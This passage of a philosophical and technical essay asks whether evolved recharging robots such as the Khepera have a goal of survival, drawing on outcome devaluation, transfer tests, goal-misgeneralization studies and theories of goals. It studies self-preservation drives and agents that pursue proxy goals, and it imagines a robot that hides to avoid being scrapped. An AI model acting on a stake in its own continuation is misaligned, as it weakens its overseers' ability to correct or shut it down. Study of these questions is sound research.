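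A robot that valued staying on would also recharge at 14 steps, because it would then run for all 14 steps instead of 10. But a robot that drives to the charger whenever its battery is low, regardless of the time, would do the same. Recharging near the end is therefore compatible with both a survival goal and a reflex.

Running out of power near the end is better evidence that the robot recharges as a means to another goal, but a fixed rule could also produce this behavior. Evolution might produce a controller that ignores a low battery whenever a clock shows fewer than 16 steps left. To rule this out, an experimenter could let the robot find out that recharging now takes only 2 steps. With 14 steps left, recharging would earn 12 points, and a robot that worked this out would go back to the charger.

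| How the robot decides | 20 steps left | 14 steps left | 14 steps left, quicker charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharges whenever the battery is low | Recharges | Recharges | Recharges |
| Ignores a low battery in the last 16 steps | Recharges | Runs flat | Runs flat |
| Compares the points each choice would earn | Recharges | Runs flat | Recharges |
| Values only staying on | Recharges | Recharges | Recharges |

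A robot could also value both work and staying on. If each step in operation is worth *v* points to it, in addition to any points for work, it should recharge when

(*n* − 6) + *nv* > 10 + 10*v*,

which is the same as

*n* > (16 + 10*v*) / (1 + *v*).

The switch comes at 16 steps when *v* is 0, as before, at 14 when *v* is 0.5, and at 13 when *v* is 1. If an experimenter knew that a robot was weighing benefits against drawbacks, the point at which it gave up recharging would roughly measure how much it valued staying on.

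A robot rewarded for charge itself would complicate this. Under the drive-reduction reward that Keramati and Gutkin proposed, an agent receives reward for restoring its battery, whatever it does with the charge afterward. An agent trained on that reward alone would recharge with 14 steps left and could look as though it valued survival, even though it would be pursuing only a full battery.

### Outcome devaluation

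Psychologists have a standard way to test whether an animal performs an action for the sake of its result. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. They then took the lever away and made some of the rats ill after they ate the food, so that they came to dislike it. When the lever returned, those rats pressed it less than rats that still liked the food.

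Pressing the lever in the final test produced no food, so the rats could not learn to stop pressing by getting the disliked food from it. They had to combine two things they already knew, that the lever produced this food and that the food was now unpleasant. Psychologists call the procedure outcome devaluation.

Rats don't always pass this test. Adams found that rats cut back on pressing after 100 rewarded presses but kept pressing after 500. The action had apparently become a habit triggered by the lever itself. An animal can therefore perform the same action as a means to a goal early in training and out of habit later.

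In a 1990 paper, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson set out two requirements for saying that an animal acts for a goal. The action has to depend on a belief that it will bring about the result, and on a desire for that result. Devaluation tests the desire. To show why the belief must also be tested, they discussed an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, who put chicks in a runway with a moving food bowl. The bowl moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so a chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. The chicks kept running toward the bowl and never learned to walk away.

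If the chicks had acted on a belief about how their movements affected the bowl, they should have learned to turn around. Their failure to do so suggests that they were not acting on one, even though chasing the bowl looks like a clear case of acting to get food. Similarly, a robot that heads for a lamp when its battery is low may be making a fixed response to the lamp.

Bernard Balleine later found that hunger does not automatically make a rat work harder for food. He trained rats to press a lever for a new food when they weren't hungry, and then made them hungry. They pressed more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. It seems they had to learn how good the food was when they were hungry before hunger could make them work harder for it.

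The 1996 Khepera avoided the charger when its battery was full and charge was useless to it, as an agent that passes a devaluation test would. But a simple switch between two reflexes would produce the same behavior, because filling the battery also changed one of the network's inputs. A proper test would keep the battery low and make the charge worthless.

An experimenter could do this with a robot that learns. Once the robot had learned to drive to a charger, she would place it directly on the charger several times, with a new fault that made it lose more points than the charge could earn. She would then disconnect the charger, start the robot some distance away on a low battery, and see whether it drove there on the first trial. The robot would set off as before if it relied on an old value for driving to the charger, but would stay away if it predicted where the drive would take it and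 what would happen there.

A similar test uses a robot whose work is about to end. With 8 steps left and enough charge for 10, its battery is low, but more charge would be useless. The robot must be able to tell how much time is left, and the test should use combinations of time and cost that it didn't meet in training. Otherwise, it could pass by following a rule it learned in training.

Floreano and Mondada don't report either kind of test on the 1996 Khepera, and its design made it very unlikely to pass. Its trials ended after 150 steps, but none of its 12 inputs measured elapsed time. Its connections were also fixed, so it could not have learned in any lasting way that the charger had become harmful.

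Elfwing and Doya don't report such a test either. Their robots lived for at most 1,200 steps, but the network that chose between foraging and mating had no input for age. With the same energy level and the same things in view, it made the same choice at step 100 as at step 1,190, when at most 10 steps remained to use the energy.

A robot that followed Wawerla and Vaughan's policy would recharge only when the later work was worth enough, which is how a robot should behave if charge is only a means. But if the designer does the calculation and gives the robot only the resulting rule, the designer is treating recharging as a means, and the robot is not. To treat it that way, the robot would have to repeat the calculation itself when the charger got slower or the work got more urgent.

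The robot that Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis built may be a better subject for a devaluation test, because it learns what each color of lamp does to its internal state. An experimenter could teach it that one color charges its battery, then teach it that the same color overheats it, without letting it drive to the lamp during this second lesson. If it avoided that lamp on its next trip, even with a low battery, that would be good evidence that it had been approaching the lamp for its effects.

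## Whether recharging carries over to new environments

In a follow-up to the Khepera experiment, Floreano moved the lamp to a different corner of the arena and left the charger where it was. The best controller drove to the lamp and stayed nearby until its battery was empty. But when the whole population kept evolving with the lamp in its new position, controllers that recharged reliably soon reappeared.

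Both results concern transfer, which is how well an evolved or trained behavior works in conditions that differ from training. Experimenters can test transfer by putting a controller in a new arena with its connections unchanged. They can also let a population of controllers keep evolving there, or use a controller whose connections change while the robot drives, so that a single robot has a chance to adjust.

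If a single robot recharged successfully in new environments, that would count against the reflex reading. It wouldn't help us choose between the instrumental and survival readings, since both predict that the robot will look for other ways to charge if its sensors and remaining battery allow it.

### Moving the lamp and disabling the charger

Floreano ran both of these tests on the best controller from generation 240. Seen from above, the charger was in the top-left corner of the arena, and he moved the lamp to the top right. The robot went to the top-right corner and drove in loops there until its battery ran out.

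In the other test, he left the lamp in place but stopped the black patch from refilling the battery. The robot started in the middle of the arena with its battery almost empty. It drove to the patch and moved all over it until the battery ran out. Seth's noise-evolved robots likewise stayed near the lamp when he removed their charger.

The robot made wider loops beside the moved lamp than on the disabled charger. Floreano suggests that the controller was probably looking for the black surface. A simpler possibility is that the network turns the robot more sharply over black floor than over gray. The robot would then make tight loops on the black patch and wide ones elsewhere near the lamp, without detecting that the patch was missing.

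Moving the lamp had the result the reflex reading predicts, but the test wasn't entirely fair. The robot could detect the small patch only by driving over it. It also normally set out for the charger with about a third of its battery left, so after reaching the wrong corner it would have had few steps left to search elsewhere.

The test would be more informative with a slower-draining battery, which would give the robot more time to search. A robot that only steers toward light when its charge is low would keep looping beside the lamp no matter how much time it had, while one that was seeking charge should eventually try the rest of the arena.

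The test doesn't rule out an internal map, either. The arena was nearly square, and Floreano points out that the lamp was the only landmark a robot could use to locate the charger. A robot with a map would have had to orient it by the lamp, so it would have gone to the wrong corner too.

The robot stayed on the disabled charger, which is weak evidence against the instrumental reading. If it had been pursuing points and had detected that the patch no longer worked, it would have left and used its last few steps to earn points on the gray floor. The evidence is weak because the robot gave up very little by staying and its ancestors had never encountered a broken charger. Staying doesn't count against the survival reading, since the patch was the only source of power the robot had ever had.

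### Further evolution in changed arenas

Floreano restarted evolution three times from the population of generation 240, once with the lamp in each of the other three corners. Each run lasted 80 generations and used the original settings.

Scores fell at first, though not drastically. When the lamp was in either corner next to the charger's, it took about 20 generations to produce a controller as good as the best from the original run. At the original pace, that is about 21 hours, compared with about 250 hours for the first 240 generations. When the lamp was in the corner opposite the charger, the best controllers recovered even faster.

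The geometry probably explains the difference. If the lamp is diagonally opposite the charger, a robot can reach the charger by driving away from the light. A controller that used to turn toward the light when the battery was low may need changes to only a few connections to turn away from it instead. If the lamp is in a neighboring corner, the robot has to steer at an angle to the light, which requires more changes. Floreano describes the adjustment as rotating an internal map of the arena. In a later review, Floreano and Mondada describe it as a rotation of "the mapping from sensors to actions", which could happen in a controller that has no map.

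Floreano also took the population that had adapted to one of the neighboring corners and put the lamp back over the charger. The best controllers immediately did nearly as well as before, so the population had not lost its earlier abilities. But its average score didn't rise over the next 30 generations, which Floreano attributes to a loss of variety among the controllers.

The population adapted to the new arena, but no individual robot did. The controller that looped beside the lamp until its battery ran flat had fixed connections, so it would have kept doing the same in trial after trial. The population recovered because selection copied and varied other controllers, including some that had done poorly in the original arena but happened to suit the new one.

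The peppered moth population changed in the same way when soot darkened the tree trunks of industrial England. Individual moths kept their color, but birds ate more of the pale ones, and the dark ones left more offspring.

We also can't tell from the recovery whether any of the robots had charge as a goal. Recharging still raised the score in the new layouts, so selection would have favored it whether the controllers were simple reflexes or something more complex.

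### The attempt with obstacles

Floreano and Mondada had much less success when they added small round obstacles made of the same material as the walls. When the obstacles were there from the start, the robots never evolved to reach the charger regularly. They then added the obstacles only after recharging had evolved. This second experiment took almost 1,000 hours, about four times as long as the original run, and even its best robots could reach the charger from very few starting positions.

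Getting around an obstacle is harder than adapting to a moved lamp, because a robot steering toward the light has to turn away from it for a while and then turn back. Evolution therefore had to produce a new skill, whereas moving the lamp only required it to adjust an existing one. The quick recovery in Floreano's follow-up seems to have depended on how easy the change was.

This failure, like those Godzik and colleagues saw with obstacles, shows more about the robots' skills than about their goals. Floreano and Mondada admitted that it raised a serious question about whether their method would work in harsher environments. They thought letting robots learn during their lives would help.

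### The Koala and controllers that change as they drive

Other transfer experiments from the same laboratory involve no battery. In one, Floreano and Mondada evolved controllers on the Khepera for 106 generations to drive around a looping maze. They then moved the population to the Koala, a six-wheeled robot 32 cm across, in a scaled-up maze. After about 30 more generations, the best controllers scored as well as they had on the Khepera. *Evolutionary On-Line Self-Organization of Autonomous Robots*, by Floreano and Urzelai, gives the figure as 20. The experiment shows that evolution can refit a controller to a new body, but it has little bearing on recharging, because the population kept evolving after the move and its task was to drive without hitting walls.

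Urzelai and Floreano, in *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, came closer to what the obstacle experiment seemed to call for. They evolved rules for changing the connections instead of the strengths of the connections. At the start of each trial, the strengths were small random numbers, and the rules then updated them ten times a second. The simplest of the four rules strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active:

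new *w* = *w* + *η*(1 − *w*)*xy*.

Here *w* is the connection's strength, *x* and *y* are the activities of the two neurons, and *η* is the rate of change. If *w* is 0.1, both activities are 0.8 and *η* is 0.3, one update raises the strength to about 0.27. The factor (1 − *w*) makes the increases smaller as the strength approaches 1.

The robot earned points by standing under a lamp, but only while the lamp was on. To switch it on, the robot first had to cross a patch of floor on the other side of the arena, where there was a black stripe on the wall. Crossing the patch earned no points in itself. The task therefore resembles recharging in one important way, because the robot had to visit an unrewarded place to earn points later. But nothing inside the robot ran low as a battery does.

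Urzelai and Floreano then stopped evolution and tested the best controllers in conditions they had not evolved in.

| Change | Adaptive connections | Fixed connections |
|---|---|---|
| Switch and lamp in new places | Score falls by about 25% | Score falls by about 65% |
| Gray or black walls instead of white | Still complete the task | Never complete the task |
| Simulation to a real Khepera | Small loss | Larger loss; robots get stuck or can't approach the lamp |
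| Khepera to Koala | Slight loss | Larger loss |

The changes in the connections were essential to completing the task. When the experimenters froze an adaptive controller's connections at random, maximum or average strengths, the controller always failed.

Even so, Urzelai and Floreano avoid calling this learning because they have no evidence that the controller acquires new knowledge or skills. The rules depend only on the activity of neurons, and the robot receives no reward signal when it does well. The attraction to the black stripe, for example, disappeared once the lamp was on.

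The results make it plausible that a single robot could adjust to a new arena layout and still recharge. To test this, an experimenter would have to give such a robot a battery and then move its charger.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied failures much like the Khepera's when the lamp was moved. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

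Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs through a level full of obstacles and enemies. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

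The agent might have learned to go to the wall or just to go right. To find out which, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through it every time.

The Khepera also still steered competently to the lamp in its new corner, although the lamp no longer marked the charger. As with the CoinRun agent, this behavior fits more than one goal. The robot may have been heading for the lamp, for a certain level of brightness or for the brightest corner. Putting the lamp in the middle of the floor would help distinguish these possibilities, much as the permeable wall did for the CoinRun agent.

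This does not prove that the robot had a goal of reaching light. Langosco and colleagues count behavior as goal-directed if the agent's path is more probable for an agent pursuing a reward than for one following an arbitrary fixed policy. They tested this in a small grid world, scoring each explanation by the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower score means a better explanation. A path to the goal's former location scored 14.1 as the pursuit of a reward and 30 as a fixed policy, so it counted as goal-directed. The path of an agent that got stuck scored 72 and 69, respectively, so it did not.

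A robot with a light-following reflex would take much the same path to the lamp as a robot that valued light. This definition would probably count both as goal-directed, so a robot's behavior could be goal misgeneralization in this sense and still be only a reflex.

More varied training often prevents the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level.

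In CoinRun, then, a few exceptions removed most of the agent's reliance on the proxy, although the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows a proxy to survive them. Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. The simulated mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

Varied environments have to separate the charger from the cue that marks it. Godzik and colleagues moved their charger for every trial, but the light still marked it, so their robots could keep relying on the light. For the Khepera, the equivalent of a randomly placed coin would be a lamp that was sometimes far from the charger.

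Encountering new environments after training could also help, if the agent can still learn. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that generalized correctly after it continued learning in the altered levels, even though it received no information about reward there. The Khepera could not continue learning because its connections were fixed.

### Foraging agents in unfamiliar worlds

Some recent simulated agents have done much better than the Khepera in places they had never been. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. Each agent has levels of health, food, drink and energy, and dies if its health reaches zero. It sees only a small area around itself, and the layout is different in every episode.

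After training, the experimenters fixed the networks' connections and tested them in new arenas. The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to patches of food they had found earlier, eating about once every 95 steps. The experimenters did not give them these locations. The agents relied on recurrent connections, which had also given the Khepera its short memory, and networks without such connections did much worse.

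The fixed controller transferred well, which a route fitted to one arena can't explain. But the new arenas were still similar to the training ones. The agents had seen varied layouts throughout training, food always came from cows, and the grid kept its size and orientation. Changing what food looks like would be a closer match to moving the Khepera's lamp.

The simulated foragers in *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026) face that change. They can tell 10 edible items from 10 poisonous ones only by color, and the colors change with the seasons. In one version, each change brings newly generated colors, so no fixed color preference can work for long. The agents receive their previous reward as an input, so they can learn which items are edible by eating them. A forager that only followed a cue, as the Khepera followed its lamp, would soon eat poison.

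A larger arena would test whether an agent allows for the length of the trip. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes recording the energy level at which an agent begins sustained movement toward its prey. If food were farther away than in training, an agent that took distance into account should set out with more energy left. An agent that always left at the same energy level would risk running out on the way, as the explorers evolved by Godzik and colleagues did when their arena grew.

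*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) tests foraging agents under a fixed set of changes to what they can observe. The agents receive their energy level and the fraction of the episode that has passed. Unlike the Khepera, they could in principle stop collecting energy near the end, but they also get a direct reward for each resource they consume, which gives them a reason to continue even when the energy is no longer useful.

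The rewards matter just as much in interpreting ForageWorld, where an agent earns 0.5 points per step when all four of its levels are above half, and 0.2 points less for each level below half. With three levels below half, it loses 0.1 points per step, so if it had no prospect of recovering, it would score higher by dying sooner. The reward is therefore not for survival itself, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with survival time. An agent that forages well in a new arena has carried over a tendency to keep its levels up, which usually keeps it alive.

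*EVAAA*, a 3D environment for training and testing such agents, has a similar limitation. Its agents must keep their food, water, temperature and bodily damage within safe bounds, and their rewards come from changes in these internal states. The platform also includes unfamiliar test environments. Success in them would be good evidence that the agents can regulate themselves flexibly, but not that they do so to serve a further goal.

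### Seeking charge anywhere is still seeking charge

Suppose a delivery robot could stay charged in any building in the world. It recognizes every type of wall socket, goes around obstacles, sets out earlier when the nearest socket is far away, and swaps its battery if there is no socket. A reflex would not explain this behavior, and it would be reasonable to say the robot had a robust goal of getting charge.

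The robot might still pursue charge as an end in itself, to make its deliveries, or to go on existing. A person who finds coffee in any foreign city wants coffee, but we can't tell whether she wants it for the taste or to stay awake for work. Moving the robot to another building wouldn't show which goal it has, because all three would lead it to look for a socket. An experimenter would have to make charge useless for the robot's work, as in outcome devaluation, or threaten the robot with something other than an empty battery.

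Poor transfer to new environments is also limited evidence against a self-preservation drive. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. Near towns, artificial lights lead many of them inland, where they die. Their mistake shows which cue they follow, but it would be rash to infer that turtles have no drives that help keep them alive. It would be equally rash to infer from the Khepera's trip to the wrong corner that the robot has no such drive.

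Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that good transfer can mislead. They trained agents to open chests in a maze. Opening a chest used up a key, and the agents earned points only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the mazes instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

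The maze layout varied throughout training, so these agents could find keys in mazes they had never seen. More tests in new mazes with plenty of chests would have suggested that they collected keys only to open chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise classify mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, in their version of the task, as mostly not useful for telling an agent that values keys from one that values only chests, and mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests as mostly useful for this.

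A robot that recharges successfully in a hundred new arenas with plenty of work to do might still keep collecting charge after the work runs out.

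## What would count as a goal of survival

A woman who leaves a burning building and later has a suspicious mole removed takes two very different actions to stay alive. A robot that recharges guards against only one danger, an empty battery.

### A strict definition

In the strict sense, an agent has a goal of self-preservation if it protects itself from various threats because they threaten its survival.

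The words "various threats" rule out agents that only keep one variable in range. A robot with a hunger-like drive to recharge might manage its battery perfectly and still roll down a staircase.

The words "acts to" rule out things that merely tend to persist. A boulder can last for a million years, and a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that in an agent, goals replace the equilibria of such systems, and norms replace laws. An agent can therefore fail to reach its goal, whereas planets, as Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency*, can't fail to obey the laws of nature.

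The hardest part to test is "because they threaten it". Suppose a robot backs away from stairs, puddles and hot pipes. It may be protecting itself, or an engineer may have given it three unrelated reflexes. A robot that avoided the stairs because of the danger should be willing to cross once it detects that someone has put a ramp over them. It should also start avoiding things it used to ignore once it has evidence that they can disable it.

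An observer can easily see a single purpose where there are only separate responses. Seth recounts the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's finding that quite different stimuli trigger each of the activities people group together as parenting in mother ducks, and that only the duckling connects them. A robot's three reflexes might likewise be unrelated except that they occur in the same machine.

Many animals would fail this definition, which is one objection to it. For example, some moths dive when they hear a hunting bat but also fly into candle flames. It seems reasonable to say that such a moth has several evolved defenses but no general goal of survival, and the definition is meant to distinguish the two.

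The definition covers both an agent that values continued operation for its own sake, as under the survival reading, and one that only needs more time to finish its work.

### The case for an early survival goal

No one needs to claim that the 1996 Khepera feared death. A more modest claim is that goals come in degrees and the robot had the beginnings of one. The argument goes like this:

1. An empty battery ended a robot's life, and selection worked through these deaths.
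2. The best controller had an internal signal of how close it was to running out, and it acted on that signal.
3. It avoided running out in a flexible way, taking different routes from different places and setting off at a battery level that depended on where it was.
4. We would credit a simple animal that did all this with a rudimentary goal of staying alive, so we should say the same of the robot.

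Floreano and Mondada lend this some support by describing behavior that evolves under a general survival criterion as "necessary for survival" and contrasting it with "a mere task".

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. The computer chose which controllers to copy after all 100 had finished their trials, so a controller that ran flat at step 50 could still have offspring. One that lasted all 150 steps was still replaced by the next generation. By the rough estimates given earlier, a robot that drives well but never finds the charger scores 0.23, while one that parks on the charger scores 0.14. The first robot's controller would therefore have tended to leave more copies, even though its battery ran out sooner.

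The premise that selection works through death better fits Elfwing and Doya's simulated Cyber Rodents, which could not mate once their energy had run out. But such selection explains only why a trait spread. Cacti have thick, waxy skins because plants with thinner skins dried out, but that doesn't make a thick skin a goal of the cactus.

Premise 2 is correct that the controller used its battery reading. But the simulated battery drained at a constant rate and refilled instantly, so the reading was always

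*b* = 1 − *k*/50,

where *k* is the number of steps since the robot was last on the black floor. In the training arena, then, a battery gauge and a timer would have given the network exactly the same input. The trial stopped when the number reached zero, so no controller ever received an input that showed what an empty battery does.

The flexibility in premise 3 is real, but it concerns only one danger and one remedy, and it failed when Floreano moved the lamp. The robot also kept away from walls, but they were not a second threat to its survival, because being near one only lowered the score. The walls were polystyrene, and nothing in the simulated battery or the trial rules made a collision fatal.

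Premise 4 depends on what entitles us to credit an animal with a goal in the first place, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Does the goal help us predict?

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can work from its physical makeup. We can assume it will do what it was designed to do, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring. Or we can take what he calls the intentional stance: we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He thinks that anything whose behavior this stance predicts reliably and in many cases really does have beliefs and desires.

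Under this approach, survival is easier to attribute than other goals, because Dennett's rule is to start with the most basic desires and survival is first on his list. We don't normally expect anyone to give a further reason for wanting to stay alive.

However, Dennett also explains that accurate predictions aren't always enough to justify attributing a goal. The attribution has to give us predictions that we could not easily have made without it. For example, we could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we knew that already.

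"The robot wants charge and believes the charger is under the lamp" does fairly well on this test. It predicts that a Khepera with a low battery will head for the lamp from a new starting point, and that it will go to the wrong corner if the lamp moves. "The robot wants to survive" makes the same predictions and adds others about dangers unrelated to the battery. Floreano and Mondada didn't test those, so their results give the larger claim no additional support.

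In Dennett's example of a thermostat, we might say that the device believes the room is too cold. But the same device could control the water level in a tank if we connected it to different parts, so its internal states are hardly about temperature at all. If we gave it several ways to detect cold and several ways to respond, such as buying fuel and checking the weather stripping, it would be much harder to use for anything else, and we would have better grounds for saying that its states were about the temperature of the room.

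The Khepera's controller is closer to the simple thermostat. Suppose we connect its battery input to the gauge on a small water tank and replace the charger with a tap that fills the tank. The same network, with the same 102 parameters, would now make the robot fetch water. Because the network can do either job without any change, it can't specifically have the robot's survival as its goal.

Dennett answers the common objection that the intentional stance makes goals depend on the observer by imagining Martians who can predict everything we do from physics alone. If they never thought of us as having beliefs and desires, they would miss real patterns, such as the many different finger movements that can place the same order for shares. The Khepera's behavior shows a small pattern of this kind, because many different sequences of wheel movements end at the charger. But, as Seth notes, taking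 the intentional stance toward an agent implies nothing about its internal mechanism. "It seeks charge" can be a good summary of the robot's behavior even if its network contains only two reflexes and a switch.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, largely agrees with Dennett but wants a stricter rule, which he calls the unity condition. We should attribute a goal only if it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. His example of behavior that fails this condition is an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus produces one kind of movement, so we can describe the whole pattern without mentioning food. Another animal might run, swim or climb to get food, guided by a smell on one occasion and a sound on another. The only thing these episodes share is that the animal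 could get food and did something likely to get it.

We can describe the Khepera's returns as a response to light and a low battery reading, so we have little need to mention charge and none to mention survival. We would have reason to attribute a goal of survival to a robot if it did many different things in response to many different cues, and the only thing those behaviors had in common was that they kept it running.

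Bennett adds that there must be some reason why the pattern will continue. The reason could be that evolution kept a set of mechanisms because they all get food, or that the animal can learn new ways of getting it. Learning seems more useful for self-preservation, because defenses that evolved against old dangers give us little reason to expect a good response to a danger that none of the animal's ancestors met.

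### What the battery unit could mean

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argue that what an internal state represents depends on its history. On their approach, known as teleosemantics, a state represents something if selection or learning gave it the function of representing that thing.

The obvious candidate for a goal of survival in the Khepera is the hidden unit h4, whose activity rose when the battery was low. If the unit helped steer the robot, its activity could mean "low charge", "go to the light" or "danger to me".

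Dretske discussed a similar puzzle about marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets line the bacteria up with the Earth's field so that they swim down, away from oxygen-rich water that would harm them. The puzzle is whether the magnets represent the direction of magnetic north or of oxygen-poor water. Millikan favored oxygen-poor water, because the bacteria's ancestors benefited from following their magnets only when the magnets pointed toward it.

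By the same reasoning, h4 would mean something like "charge is low, and the charger is this way". Steering toward the light on a low battery helped the robot's ancestors only because the charger was there, and "go to the light" leaves out this reason the response spread. On the first reading, the robot made a mistake when it drove to the moved lamp, whereas a unit that meant only "go to the light" would have guided it correctly.

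"Danger to me" poorly describes what the unit represents. The unit played no known part in avoiding any other harm, and selection kept the response because it led to more points. Low charge did endanger the robot by ending the trial, but that does not settle what the unit represents. Almost every adaptation helped an animal's ancestors to survive or reproduce, so if that were enough to determine content, hunger, thirst and the pain of a burn would all mean the same thing. They are useful partly because they mean different things and call for different responses.

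Dretske's own view gives less support to the idea that the Khepera has a goal. He held that what a state means can explain an individual's behavior only if the state came to control that behavior through learning during the individual's life, and the Khepera's connections never changed while it drove. The robot that learned which color of lamp would charge it comes closer to meeting this condition. Bennett thinks that either evolution or learning can give a state's meaning this explanatory role.

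Bennett also offers a way to settle such questions without relying on history. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes at bits of bark that blow past. We could say that it takes the bark for a fly, or that it just wants small, dark things. If it also catches flies in other ways and ignores bark the rest of the time, it probably wants flies. The Khepera had no other way to get charge, so this method gives us no reason to say that its goal was the charger rather than the light. For an animal with so little other behavior, Bennett thinks it may be a mistake to speak of beliefs and desires at all.

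A well-known objection to teleosemantics, which goes back to Donald Davidson, is that it seems to make history matter too much. If a programmer typed 102 random numbers and happened to produce the 1996 controller exactly, the robot would drive just as the evolved one did, but h4 would mean nothing, because nothing had selected it. Defenders can answer that a lump of tissue that formed by chance would not have the function of pumping blood, even if it looked just like a heart. That is a fair reply about functions, but it doesn't help predict how the robot will behave in a new danger, because the two robots would behave identically.

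### Having something at stake

Other authors look for the basis of goals in the organism's own activity. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, propose an "organismic path to teleosemantics". The broader approach, called enactivism, starts from the fact that a living cell continually produces and repairs its own parts, including the membrane that holds it together. If this activity stops, the cell falls apart, so conditions can be good or bad for the cell itself, whether or not anyone observes it.

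The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, argues that an organism also needs adaptivity, the ability to regulate itself in relation to the limits within which it can survive. For example, a cell shows adaptivity if it swims away from acid before being damaged, rather than continuing until the acid kills it.

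Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether a Khepera robot is an agent just because it can move around an arena. They require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate this activity by its own norms.

| Case | Marks itself off | Active source | Norms of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tremors in a person with Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No |
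| A kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is acting as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues say that we should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms from outside, such as by optimizing a fixed external function. The Khepera robot's fitness function was external in this way. They also say that a robot usually counts as a single thing only because its parts are bolted together and its designer finds it useful to treat them as one.

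Critics doubt that self-maintenance is enough for purpose. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) objects that some nonliving chemical reactions, which speed up their own production, meet the definition of autopoiesis without having any purpose. It also argues that self-organizing systems use up energy and materials and so undermine the conditions they depend on. A candle flame, for example, keeps itself alight by melting its fuel and drawing in fresh air, but it burns through the candle in the process. We don't suppose that the flame is trying to stay lit. Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity partly answers the objection, since a flame does nothing special when it is about to go out.

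The same article argues that these theories can't identify who ultimately benefits from an activity. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, but its colony benefits. If the bee's own continued existence sets its norms, stinging looks like a failure, even though it is what guard bees normally do.

Something can also have a stake in survival without acting on it, as the kitten does, and the reverse seems possible too. A steel robot might climb above floodwater, hide when its owner comes to scrap it, and store spare batteries. Its parts would last for years even if it did none of this, so by the enactive standard it may have little or nothing at stake. It would still be strange to deny that it was trying to preserve itself.

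Enactive authors can accommodate such a robot to some extent. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that norms could come from other self-sustaining patterns, such as habits. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, considers whether a habit might have an identity of its own beyond that of the organism. But a habit's continuation is not the same as the agent's, since a habit such as smoking can sustain itself for decades while harming the smoker.

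### The power cable and the real battery

The 1996 Khepera lost very little when its simulated battery ran out. A cable supplied its power and connected it to a workstation, which ran the neural network. The robot's own processor only read the sensors and controlled the motors. After the simulated battery reached zero, the robot still had power and the workstation still stored the network's 102 numbers.

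When the trial ended, the robot could no longer earn points, and this is what people call its death. Its body and controller still existed, and neither had done anything to keep itself in existence.

The robot's battery was simulated, and a cable powered its wheels. This matters a great deal on the enactive view but not on the others. Dennett's test depends only on how well we can predict the robot, and we can predict it equally well with or without the cable. Under teleosemantics, the robot's goals depend on what selection favored, and the simulated battery affected selection regardless of what powered the wheels.

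Floreano and Mondada were developing a real charger at the time that gripped the robot, disconnected the neural network, charged the built-in battery, and then reconnected the network and released the robot. They also note that the whole program could run on the robot's own processor. With both changes, the battery would power the network, the network would drive the robot to the charger, and the charger would recharge the battery. Each process would depend on the others, much as Barandiaran and colleagues require of a self-sustaining system.

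A real battery would therefore give the robot a stake of sorts in staying charged, but a small one. A robot with a drained battery stays intact and works again once someone charges it, whereas a living cell that runs out of energy breaks down.

Replacing the simulated battery with a real one might make running flat bad for the robot, but it would not make the robot recharge in order to avoid running flat. If the real gauge gave the same readings as the simulated one, the same 102 numbers in the robot's controller would produce the same movements.

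### Three thought experiments

The real charger switched the controller off and then on again. Suppose we build one that never switches the controller back on. A robot is 3 steps from this charger, has 10 steps of charge left, and earns 1 point for each step it works. Entering the charger would fill its battery but end its operation permanently.

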